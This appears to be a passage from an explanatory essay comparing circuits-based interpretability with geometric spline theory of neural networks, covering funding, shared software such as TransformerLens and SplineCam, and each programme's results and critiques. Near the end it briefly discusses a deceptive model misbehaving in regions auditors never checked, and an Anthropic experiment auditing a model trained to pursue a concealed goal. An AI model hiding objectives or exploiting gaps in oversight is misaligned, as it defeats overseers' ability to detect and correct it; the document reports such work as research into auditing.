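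| Berkeley collaboration | $10 million | 8 | $250,000 |
| THEORINET | $10 million | 6 | $333,000 |
| Erlangen AI Hub | £10 million | 6 | £333,000 |

The Erlangen AI Hub's funding was divided unevenly. An equal share would have been £1.67 million, but Durham received £1 million, and *Hub Directors and Co-Investigators*, published by the Hub, lists £1.4 million for Southampton. Durham said its share would pay for two postdoctoral researchers, two doctoral students and events. That is a useful addition to a mathematics department, but it is small compared with Anthropic's interpretability team, which had 18 people in 2024.

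How funding is arranged matters even when the amounts are equal, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two programmes each have $1.5 million a year for five years. One funds 14 doctoral students, two at each of seven universities. The other employs seven experienced researchers in one office, at twice the cost per person. If the students spend half their time on courses, background reading and job applications, both programmes get 35 person-years of research.

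Each of the 14 students needs original results for a thesis, so they have good reason to choose separate problems. The seven employees can all work on the same obstacle, and their manager can ask one of them to spend six months on software that wouldn't count towards a doctorate. Most of the students leave after five years and their successors have to learn the subject from the beginning, while the employees can stay and use what they have learned. A university grant and the Anthropic team that kept working on polysemantic neurons differ in roughly this way.

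The British rules did not let hubs spend the grant on doctoral studentships, so Durham's two students presumably had other funding, although the university described them as part of the award. Students with other funding could join a hub as long as their work was not on the "critical path" of its research, meaning that nobody else's work should have to wait for theirs. This protects students from being treated as cheap staff and the hub from delays when a thesis goes wrong. It also means that students could not do a job like Anthropic's shuffling of 100 terabytes of activations, which the rest of the project had to wait for.

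The American teams coordinated their work to some extent. The Berkeley collaboration planned a central programme for postdoctoral researchers, exchange visits and an annual summer school. Investigators in both NSF-Simons collaborations had to attend yearly meetings in New York. Baraniuk's naval team planned an annual workshop and expected to do most other business by teleconference. But the investigators still had their own laboratories and subjects. Tibshirani said he looked forward to working with leaders in other fields. BigDATAwire reported that most of Berkeley's activities were to take place at the Simons Institute in programmes "of varying themes". Such meetings help investigators exchange ideas without committing them to a common agenda.

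From 2018 to 2024, Baraniuk's group, including Balestriero, studied how networks partition input space and applied the idea to training methods, image generators and changes late in training. Balestriero continued to publish with the group after he moved to Meta. A university laboratory can evidently pursue one idea for years, but it is still smaller than a company team and depends heavily on its professor and on students who will leave.

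Spreading the money also has advantages. If one of 14 problems is a dead end, work on the other 13 can continue, whereas Anthropic and DeepMind had to redirect whole teams when circuits research disappointed them. Former students can set up their own groups, and people at different universities are freer to criticise one another than colleagues with the same manager. A funder who doesn't know which theory of deep learning is right has good reason to pay for several. But a programme funded this way will grow more slowly than a rival whose backers have already chosen one approach.

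By 2026 British funders were trying more concentrated funding. Research Connect's *Opportunity to Lead a Fundamental AI Research Lab* describes a call for one laboratory, with up to £6 million from EPSRC for the first 18 months and three million GPU hours. A separate grant would train at least ten students. If the laboratory passed a review, it would receive up to £32 million, extending the whole programme to six years. The call set no research priorities beyond "novel fundamental AI development", so geometers could apply, but that condition suits people who want to build new kinds of AI better than people who want to explain existing networks.

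## Did shared software favour circuits research?

Studying the inside of a network requires code that reads its activations, changes them and displays the results. Free libraries spare newcomers from writing most of this code. They can also produce increasing returns, because users make a library more useful to the next person by reporting errors, writing tutorials and adding models. Circuits research had such a library before the field had a name. Newcomers to geometric theory had less to work with, either because nobody had built the tools or because its calculations are harder.

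### From Lucid to ready-made features

In March 2018, Google Brain released Lucid, a library for making pictures of what neurons respond to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced Lucid and notebooks that ran in a browser, so readers could reproduce the pictures in a *Distill* article by pressing a button.

OpenAI then released Microscope in April 2020 (InfoQ, 2020), a month after the Circuits thread began. The website showed pictures of the neurons in several well-known vision models and gave each neuron its own web address. If a researcher claimed that one neuron in InceptionV1 detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, anyone could look up all three neurons. OpenAI said that Microscope cut the time needed to explore neurons from minutes to seconds, and that this speed had been essential for discovering unexpected features.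 It also saved other researchers the hundreds of hours of GPU time that making the pictures could take. Shan Carter was one of the three main contributors, and Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh helped, so most of the people who built the tool needed it themselves.

Language models required different software. In December 2021, *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described a tool of the same name that Anthropic had built for its own staff. After Neel Nanda left the company and tried independent research, he became "extremely frustrated" with the public alternatives and wrote his own library, first called EasyTransformer and later TransformerLens. Its users can load a language model, store any of its activations, and alter them while the model runs. Nanda said Garcon inspired the library's main features, so outsiders benefited from Anthropic's engineering even though they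 could not use Garcon itself.

TransformerLens was cheap to maintain. In 2025 its maintainer, Bryce Meyer, asked donors on the funding website Manifund for $10,000 to cover two months' work, and Nanda paid for those two months. The work addressed the library's main weakness, which was that researchers couldn't study a new type of model in TransformerLens until somebody had rewritten it there. Version 3.0 uses the original model instead and adds a standard set of access points. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reported support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with about two dozen model families in version 2.0.

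Two later libraries, pyvene and nnsight, also work with networks that are not language models. Zhengxuan Wu and co-authors wrote pyvene, and David Bau's group at Northeastern University developed nnsight. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows how amplifying three neurons in a language model reverses the meaning of its output, from "truth" to "lie". The change took three lines of code with nnsight and six with PyTorch, the general framework that nnsight runs on.

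nnsight is more useful for working with models that are too large for one machine than for saving three lines of code. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of GPU memory. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service from the same group, keeps large open models running on shared hardware. The user's computer sends a description of the experiment, and NDIF runs it on the model and returns only the values the user asked for. The NSF funded nnsight and NDIF, and Open Philanthropy supported several of the researchers.

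Sparse autoencoders created another need, because they must be trained before anyone can use their features. Joseph Bloom's SAELens is a library for training them, and Meyer directed users to it in *TransformerLens 2.0* when he removed a similar function from his own library. Google DeepMind trained autoencoders for its open Gemma models and released them for free as Gemma Scope. The website Neuronpedia lets people look up features without training or running anything, and in 2026 it announced collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF.

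In May 2025 Anthropic released software for circuit tracing, which draws a graph of the features that led a model to a particular output. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed the library with mentors from the company (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) observed in *circuit-tracer* that the earlier tools for finding and checking such circuits had been complex and scattered across several libraries.

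Newcomers could also take a course, Callum McDougall's ARENA tutorials on mechanistic interpretability, which came with exercises, solutions and plenty of code to copy. Students build GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch and then replicate a published circuit. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) offered a "beginner's roadmap" with one workflow for studying features and another for circuits.

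### A newcomer's project in circuits research

A student's first project might be to find out how GPT-2 Small decides which of two people receives something. With TransformerLens, the student loads the model in a browser notebook and runs it on two prompts:

- A: "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave the bag to"
- B: "When John and Mary went to the shop, Mary gave the bag to"

The model should continue prompt A with "Mary" and prompt B with "John". One command runs a prompt and stores all the activations. The student then computes s, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". Suppose s is 3 for A and −3 for B.

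Next, the student runs B again but replaces the output of one attention head with that head's stored output from A. The model recalculates everything that depends on it. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens, or the stored values would end up at the wrong words. If s rises from −3 to −1.5, the share of the gap that this head has closed is

(s after replacement − s for B) / (s for A − s for B) = (−1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.25.

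Activation patching can test every attention head in GPT-2 Small in 144 runs, because the model has 12 layers of 12 heads. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the technique on a data-centre machine with a model about twelve times as large. A batch of 32 examples took about 0.2 seconds with TransformerLens and less than 0.1 seconds with the three other libraries they tested. Even at 0.2 seconds a run, a student could rank all 144 heads within half a minute.

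The ranking gives the student a real finding to show a supervisor on the first day, but it does not explain the behaviour. A score of 0.25 suggests that the head carries information about which name appears twice, but does not show how the head gets that information. Heads also affect one another, so their scores need not add up to 1. Testing every combination of heads would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs, which is impossible, so researchers follow up the heads that look important.

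### A newcomer's project in geometry

A student of geometry could start with SplineCam, a free program that computes the linear regions on a two-dimensional slice of a network's input space. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) described it as the first provably exact method for computing this geometry over a chosen region, and provided a browser demonstration.

The method is easiest to follow on a network with only two inputs, x and y, each between −1 and 1. Its first layer has two neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(y). Its second layer has one, g = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 0.5). The first layer cuts the square of possible inputs along x = 0 and y = 0, which leaves four quarters. In each quarter, the sum inside the second-layer neuron simplifies to a different formula:

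| Quarter | Sum inside the second-layer neuron | New cut | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| x and y positive | x + y − 0.5 | x + y = 0.5 | 2 |
| Only x positive | x − 0.5 | x = 0.5 | 2 |
| Only y positive | y − 0.5 | y = 0.5 | 2 |
| Neither positive | −0.5 | None | 1 |

The network therefore has seven regions. The second neuron's boundary rises vertically from the bottom edge, turns diagonally at y = 0, and runs horizontally from x = 0 to the left edge. SplineCam repeats this procedure for every layer. It finds the points where the lines cross, treats the line segments between them as a graph, and searches for the smallest closed loops, each enclosing one region. It can then find the boundary between two classes in the same way.

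For an image classifier, the student chooses three images and marks out a polygon on the plane they define in the space of all possible images. Humayun and colleagues used one such slice to compare two networks trained on handwritten digits. The fully connected network had 318 regions in the slice, while the convolutional network, which had slightly fewer parameters, had 8,814. They also generated images lying exactly on a convolutional network's boundary between "2" and "3". Some clearly looked like threes, which suggests that the network had put the boundary in the wrong place.

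This is also a respectable result for a beginner, and unlike the ranking of attention heads, it is exact. A student who wants the linear map at only one input does not need SplineCam, because PyTorch's standard derivative function gives the matrix A_r. The larger difference was in what a student could do next. SplineCam came with a demonstration and sample code, whereas the TransformerLens page points newcomers to ARENA, a reading list, a glossary, videos, a Slack group and a list of 200 open problems.

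Topologists also had software. Ripser and GUDHI can find holes in a cloud of points, such as a network's activations. But these are general mathematical tools, so a student has to decide which activations to use and what a hole in them would mean.

Popular libraries for graph neural networks, such as PyTorch Geometric and the Deep Graph Library, are tools for geometric deep learning. This list omits them because they do not help with tasks such as finding the linear regions of an image classifier.

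### What better software could have fixed

Some of SplineCam's limitations are in its engineering. It accepts PyTorch networks made of supported layers in sequence, and users have to write extra code for any other layer. Most calculations need double precision, which uses a lot of memory. The search for regions runs on a single processor thread. For simplicity, Humayun and colleagues also replaced max-pooling layers with average pooling in their larger networks, although their theory covers both.

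A good programmer could improve all of this, and money was probably not the obstacle. Richard Baraniuk's $7.5 million naval team award, the NSF and the US Air Force all helped pay for SplineCam, and two months of work on TransformerLens had cost $10,000. A geometry group could have hired a maintainer on similar terms, but it had less reason to, because university researchers get little credit for maintaining software and fewer people were asking for geometry software.

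Better programming would help much less with the number of regions. SplineCam took 134 seconds to find 132,569 regions on a slice through the input space of a one-layer network with 1,000 neurons, or about 1,000 regions a second. In a three-dimensional slice, 1,000 neurons could create up to 167 million regions, which would take about two days to find at that speed. In ten dimensions, the maximum is over 10²³ regions, which would take about eight trillion years. A program a million times faster would still need about eight million years, and the full input space of that network had 8,002 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues proposed extending SplineCam to higher-dimensional slices, which would be useful but could not lead to a complete map of a large network.

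Even flat slices take longer to compute in deeper networks. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, SplineCam needed about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. This is practical for a few slices, and Humayun and colleagues suggested that a single slice might be enough to characterise the regions around an image. In their test, the average region size varied about ten times less between randomly oriented slices than the sizes of individual regions varied within a slice. But averages normally vary less than individual values, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

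The method fails on language models for a different reason, since their attention layers have no exact linear regions. Humayun and colleagues had a similar problem with a network that used sine waves, and they replaced each wave with a few straight pieces, which hardly affected the network's performance. A student might try this with attention, but the regions would belong to an approximation of the model, without the exactness that made the method attractive.

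Circuits researchers can't search everything either, since there are 2¹⁴⁴ combinations of heads. Their advantage is that an incomplete search often produces something they can interpret and test, such as a handful of heads that matter for one task. Shared software made this partial search easy, but it was feasible without it, since changing those three neurons takes only six lines of PyTorch.

### Did the software come before the research?

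If software caused the growth of circuits research, the growth should have followed the public releases. The order of events is mixed:

| Date | Result in circuits research | Public software |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | – | Lucid |
| March 2020 | Start of the Circuits thread | – |
| April 2020 | – | OpenAI Microscope |
| December 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | – |
| March 2022 | *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* | – |
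| August 2022 | – | TransformerLens |
| March 2025 | *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | – |
| May 2025 | – | Circuit-tracing library |

In vision, Lucid was already two years old when the Circuits thread began, and OpenAI used it to make the pictures in Microscope. Both tools were free, yet few researchers outside OpenAI published on circuits in the years that followed. Lucid did attract interest. In January 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded that 4,683 GitHub users had bookmarked it, though some of them probably wanted to make psychedelic art with it. Lucid's volunteers never adapted it to the second version of TensorFlow, the framework it depended on, and the last change to the code dates from February 2023.

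In language models, circuits research came before the shared software. The Transformer Circuits Thread published its mathematical framework and its work on induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, before TransformerLens existed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presented its circuits two months before outsiders could use the circuit-tracing library. Anthropic's researchers had good software, Garcon, for their early work, but it was private. It may have helped them greatly without explaining why anyone else took up circuits research.

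TransformerLens is the best candidate for a tool that brought people into the field. The five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's data had 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, the year after its release, and 100 in 2025. TransformerLens had 954 GitHub stars in May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, and about 2,000 by August 2025, when SourcePulse listed 626 for nnsight. A commenter on Manifund wrote in 2025 that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from researchers at Meta and Redwood Research. Even if many of the repositories were student exercises, that is wide use for a specialist tool.

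But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three months after Nanda created the repository, and interest in language models surged. The dates are too close together to separate the library's effect from that of the surge. Nanda's influence is also hard to separate from his library's. The TransformerLens page showcases eight pieces of research that involved the library, and Nanda was an author of five.

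There is some direct evidence that the library sped up research. The code for the 2022 study of how GPT-2 Small handles sentences like those about John and Mary is in *Easy-Transformer*, a modified copy of Nanda's library that keeps the library's old name. ARENA then turned that study into an exercise, so a finding made with the software was used to train new users. Such feedback can widen an existing lead. The other tools came too late to have started the growth. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented nnsight in 2024, and many of the 2025 conference papers must have been under way before the circuit-tracing release.

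Convenience may also have influenced which models people studied. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that, of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives about 25%. Better open models were available by then, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspected that engineering difficulties kept researchers from using them. They had a reason to favour this explanation, because they were presenting a tool to remove those difficulties. Nanda, by contrast, thought small models were enough for many important problems and counted this among the field's attractions.

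Geometric theorists released SplineCam, their most accessible tool, only six months after TransformerLens appeared. It had the advantage of working on the image classifiers that circuits researchers had first studied. But by 2023, many of the students who wanted to look inside a network were interested in language models, which SplineCam could not analyse however well it was maintained.

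## What had each programme achieved on its merits?

Good software cannot produce results if there is nothing to find, so the two programmes' results also need comparing. A reasonably fair comparison asks whether researchers can explain a specific behaviour, such as recognising a curve, whether they can predict the effect of changing part of a network, whether their methods work on large current models, and whether they can guarantee anything about what a network will do. Circuits researchers care most about explanation and prediction, while geometric theorists have the better claim to offering guarantees.

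### Depth and the number of regions

The best-known geometric result concerns why deep networks can do more than shallow ones. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that a layer can fold its input space, mapping several distant regions to the same output region. Later layers then apply the same computation to all of them.

In a network with one input, two neurons can compute 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. Each further identical layer doubles the number of straight pieces in the graph. Ten such layers, with 20 neurons in total, produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, whereas a single layer of 20 neurons can produce at most 21.

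Such a construction needs carefully chosen weights, however, and Raghu and colleagues pointed out that there was no evidence that a trained network ever resembles one. They derived an upper limit on the number of regions that holds for any weights. In a network with two inputs and three layers of 20 neurons, the first layer's 20 lines cut the plane into at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions. Each later layer can cut every existing region into at most 211 pieces, so the limit is 211³, or about 9.4 million regions.

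Real networks have far fewer regions than the theoretical maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the average number of regions in a randomly initialised network has a bound that does not depend on depth. On a plane through the input space, the number is roughly half the square of the number of neurons. A network with three layers of 20 neurons therefore has about 1,800 regions, almost the same as one with a single layer of 60. Training on handwritten digits barely changed the number, and it stayed far below the maximum even when the task was to memorise data, where more regions would have helped.

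In their other paper of that year, on regions along a line, Hanin and Rolnick also added a little random noise to the weights of a network built to produce a sawtooth, much like the ten-layer example above, and most of the pieces disappeared. Raghu and colleagues had found that a path through the input space grows exponentially longer with depth, but in 2021 Hanin, Rolnick and a co-author proved that in ReLU networks with standard initialisation the expected length does not grow with depth.

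Theorists did good science by testing a popular explanation of deep learning and finding that it failed for typical networks. But the programme lost its most quotable result, because region counts no longer explained why depth helps in practice. They had also never explained what a particular network had learned.

### What spline theory explained

Spline theory held up better. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) proved that a large class of networks is a chain of max-affine splines, functions that take the largest of several linear formulas. This had a practical use. Such a network scores a picture against a template for each class, and if two templates overlap, a picture of one class also scores highly for the other. They added a training penalty that pushed the templates towards right angles, and reported significantly better classification on three standard image collections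 without changing the network's design.

Later work explained why some common engineering tricks help. Many networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Balestriero and colleagues report in their survey that skip connections limit how uneven the curvature of the training error can be, which makes it easier for training to reduce the error. Networks without them have no such limit. Another trick, batch normalisation, rescales each neuron's input using the average and spread of the current training examples. Engineers knew that it worked but not why. On the spline account, it moves the region boundaries towards the training data, so the network starts with its finest divisions where they are needed.

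The four questions are about individual trained models, so judging by them undervalues results like these, which concern whole families of networks and how they learn. A funder who wanted better training methods would rank the two programmes differently from one who wanted to audit a chatbot.

Spline theory also passes the intervention test in at least one case, where it predicted what to change in an image generator and the change worked. An image generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. Within a region of inputs, it does so with a fixed matrix A, which stretches the region's volume by a factor of √det(AᵀA). If the factor is 4, evenly spaced inputs give outputs that are spread four times as thinly, so drawing four times as many inputs from that region evens out the coverage. Balestriero and colleagues applied this to StyleGAN2, a generator whose training photographs of faces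 over-represented women with dark hair. It then produced 41% more male faces, with no retraining. The proof guarantees even coverage of the pictures the network can make, but it does not guarantee a fair balance of people.

Geometry is strongest at providing guarantees. OpenBox gives the exact formula behind a decision, and engineers have used the same on-or-off structure to verify safety properties. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLU neurons. No circuits researcher has offered a comparable guarantee for a system of practical importance.

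An exact formula may still be hard to interpret. Chu and colleagues found that networks selected much more meaningful input features when training forced their weights to be sparse and non-negative. This is useful for designing networks, but it also suggests that the exact formulas of an ordinary network often mean little to a person.

### The problem of size

Exactness becomes much less useful as networks grow. Consider one layer of 16,384 ReLU neurons that reads 4,096 dimensions, which is a realistic size for a language model with several billion parameters. The classical formula allows

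C(16384, 0) + C(16384, 1) + … + C(16384, 4096)

regions. The sum stops a quarter of the way through the possible terms, so a standard upper bound for it is 2 to the power of 16,384 × H, where

H = −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.8113.

This comes to about 2¹³²⁹². The sum is smaller, about 2¹³²⁸⁵, a number with 4,000 digits. Hanin and Rolnick's low averages don't reduce this count, because a single layer with random weights has the maximum number of regions given by the formula.

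A geometric theorist can reply that almost none of these regions matter. A quadrillion tokens passing through a layer would reach at most a quadrillion regions, a tiny share of the total. It may be enough to study the regions that real inputs reach. Balestriero and colleagues approximate the number of regions near each training example by counting the boundaries that pass close to it, which is quick to compute.

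Sampling, however, loses the guarantee that comes from checking every region. An auditor who has checked a million regions knows nothing for certain about the next one, and a deceptive model would misbehave in the regions nobody had checked. At this scale, geometric methods lose their main advantage over circuits, and the case for using them instead depends on whether their measurements are informative.

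The attention layers of a language model do not have exact linear regions. For example, a head that assigns scores s₁ and s₂ to two earlier tokens gives the first a weight of 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)) and multiplies that weight by information from the token. Both the weight and the information depend on the input, and the weight changes smoothly, so no finite set of linear maps reproduces the result. Many language models have also replaced ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, with smooth functions such as GELU, whose slope changes gradually, so their layers without attention have no exact linear regions either.

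### Geometry on language models

Theorists have tried several ways around this, including studying a simplified transformer. *Geometric Capacity of Transformers* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of linear regions in "tropical" transformers, where each attention head selects the highest-scoring token instead of blending several. The bounds are rigorous, but they apply to a model that nobody uses in practice.

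In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) applied the geometry to a more practical task, detecting toxic text. They used seven numbers per layer to describe where an input falls in that layer's partition, which gave 224 numbers for Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. A linear classifier using these numbers scored 99.18 on a scale where 100 means every toxic text ranks above every harmless one and 50 is no better than chance. The best of six widely available toxicity detectors scored 82.08. With only the first three layers, the classifier scored 94.68 and took about as long as the fastest of those detectors.

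This shows that region-based measurements carry useful information about a real language model, but not that regions were necessary. The results table compares the method with ready-made detectors but not with the obvious alternative, an ordinary probe trained on the same model's activations. The classifier also does not explain how the model represents toxicity.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, came closer to an explanation. They started from the last layer of a language model, which is linear and gives each token j the score W_j·z + b_j, where z is the final list of activations. They assigned the token a centre c_j = W_j/2 and a weight ν_j = b_j + ‖W_j‖²/4. A little algebra then gives

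‖z − c_j‖² − ν_j = ‖z‖² − (W_j·z + b_j).

The term ‖z‖² is the same for every token, so the token with the highest score also has the smallest value on the left. The space of activations therefore divides into flat-sided cells, one for each token that can score highest. This division is exact in any model with such a last layer. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as a cell, and a category such as "pet" as a group of cells. They then track which cells an activation passes through in the earlier layers, and report that this recovers the correct factual answer when a misleading prompt interferes.

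At the last layer, being in the cell for "dog" means only that the model ranks "dog" first, so the new vocabulary adds little there. The vocabulary's usefulness depends on whether the cells remain meaningful in earlier layers, and in July 2026 the work was a preprint that others had barely had time to test. Ma and Wolfinger also acknowledged limits to the wider programme, writing that counting regions does not by itself make a model interpretable. They cited a 2025 study in which some of the geometric structures reported in language models appeared just as readily for random, meaningless sets of concepts.

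The geometric programme was still active in 2026, when *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* built on the older spline theory to study unusually large activations. But the programme had produced nothing comparable to the best circuits work in explaining how a language model carries out a particular task.

### Circuits in small models

When circuits research began to attract money, its best evidence was still the curve detectors in InceptionV1. Chris Olah and his colleagues drew artificial curves at many angles and found that as a curve turned, one detector's activation fell while its neighbour's rose, as their explanation predicted. They also replaced the detectors with hand-written versions, which recovered half of the accuracy lost by removing the originals. They had successfully predicted the effect of an intervention, but the unrecovered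 half showed how much the best available explanation left out.

*In-Context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) moved the programme to language models. Induction heads can continue a repeated sequence only because an earlier head records, at each token, which token came before it. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models of up to 13 billion parameters and found that induction heads appeared early in training, just as the models suddenly became better at using earlier text to predict later text.

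A one-layer model cannot normally form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough, the sudden improvement appeared in one-layer models as well. They considered their causal evidence strong for small attention-only models, but stated at the start of the paper that they had only correlations for large models.

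The most complete circuit described in this period is the one GPT-2 Small uses to finish the sentences about John and Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. A second group uses this information to reduce a third group's attention to "John", and the third group then copies "Mary" into the answer.

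Wang and colleagues then tested whether the 26 heads were enough. They replaced the output of every other head with its average over other sentences, which removed any information about the names in question. The full model preferred the correct name by an average score of 3.56, and the circuit alone scored 3.10, or 87% of this. They also tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the effects. Removing randomly chosen heads affected both similarly. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found combinations of heads whose removal affected the two very differently, so the explanation was incomplete.

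Removing the three main heads that copy the name unexpectedly reduced the score by only about 5%, because other heads that had been doing little took over the job. This counts in favour of circuits research, since the researchers found the backup heads because their hypothesis was precise enough to be proved wrong. It also counts against circuits research, since a network that reroutes its work is hard to describe as a fixed diagram.

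The figure of 87% also depends on how the test is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores change a good deal with seemingly minor choices, such as what replaces the removed heads. So 87% is not the share of the model's behaviour that Wang and colleagues understood. Still, they proposed an explanation of a specific behaviour in a language model and tested it. The explanation partly failed the test, but geometric theory had nothing comparable.

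### Circuits in production models

Sparse autoencoders extended circuits research to commercial models. Amplifying the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet changed the model's behaviour in the way the feature's label suggested. But the features found this way left large gaps. Claude could name all the London boroughs, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

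OpenAI measured the loss in terms of training computation. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computation. The features therefore omitted much of what GPT-4 had learned from the extra training.

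Attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, connect features into circuits. Anthropic's researchers trained a dictionary of 30 million features to stand in for the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku that process each token separately. In the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas led to features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result would have been unlikely if the explanation had merely sounded plausible.

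They also reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs showed only part of the mechanism. The graphs take as given which tokens each attention head attends to, so they do not explain why it attends to them. In a companion paper on the method, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the best stand-in for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

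Circuits researchers have begun to prove guarantees about models trained on toy problems. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Knowing how a model worked let them write shorter proofs, since they no longer had to check every input. The approach is attractive because it would combine the strengths of the two programmes, but a model that finds the largest of a few numbers is far simpler than Claude.

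### The case against circuits

The most damaging evidence came from inside the field. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in a user's request.

The rival method, a linear probe, was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that were not in its training data. No single autoencoder feature was sufficient. A combination of about 20 features did well on the kinds of request used in training but clearly worse on new ones. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests that the reconstruction lost some of the relevant information.

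In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder features on 113 datasets. Some tests used conditions that should have favoured the features, such as very few examples or wrong labels. The features sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets but had no consistent advantage.

DeepMind's team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders in March 2025 and had changed its goals by December. In a statement of its "pragmatic vision", the team set aside the ambition of nearly complete reverse engineering. It would instead choose problems that mattered for safety, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try simple methods such as probes or prompts before complicated ones. The team had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failings of circuits research, since its leader, Neel Nanda, had done as much as anyone to popularise it.

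The good replies to the DeepMind result narrow its scope more than they overturn it. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only look for something that researchers have already thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues made this point in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Olah's original argument was also about unknown failures, so a contest to detect a known one does not test it.

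*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which four teams tried to find the concealed goal a model had been trained to pursue. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but the successful teams could also search the training data, which outside auditors of a commercial model are unlikely to be able to do. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for looking inside models than for any particular method of doing so.

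Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, attacked the field's aim, arguing that a neural network is a complex system, like the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracing molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and they reasoned that the model would hardly have needed to be so large if a paragraph could explain it to a person. Shortening the explanation also leaves out unusual cases, where much of the danger lies.

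Hendrycks and Hiscott supported this with a list of disappointing results. Researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT responded to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used different text. DeepMind spent months finding the components that handled one task in its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, but those components worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". They added that the attention the field receives should depend on its track record, and not primarily on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

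The argument about size is weaker than it looks, because an auditor may need to understand only a few of a model's behaviours. Wang and colleagues explained one behaviour of GPT-2 Small without compressing the whole model into a paragraph. The argument about unusual cases is harder to answer, since an explanation that accounts for 87% of an average can miss the cases that matter. The list is also uneven because it includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect a decision and involve no circuits. The article opens with the claim that DeepMind had deprioritised mechanistic interpretability, but the team's announcement in March was about sparse autoencoders.

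Hendrycks also had an alternative to promote, representation engineering, which he had helped to develop. It identifies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without tracing how they arise. In a comment below the article, one reader objected that this method makes some of the same assumptions as the work Hendrycks criticised, since it also treats concepts as straight directions. Another reader described a small language model fine-tuned on Marcus Aurelius, in which 13 of 15 features had almost no effect when removed. Three of five groups of features that were active together had between two and seven times the effect of the best single feature. This was one person's unreviewed result, but it suggests that the problem may lie more in studying single features than in trying to look inside the model.

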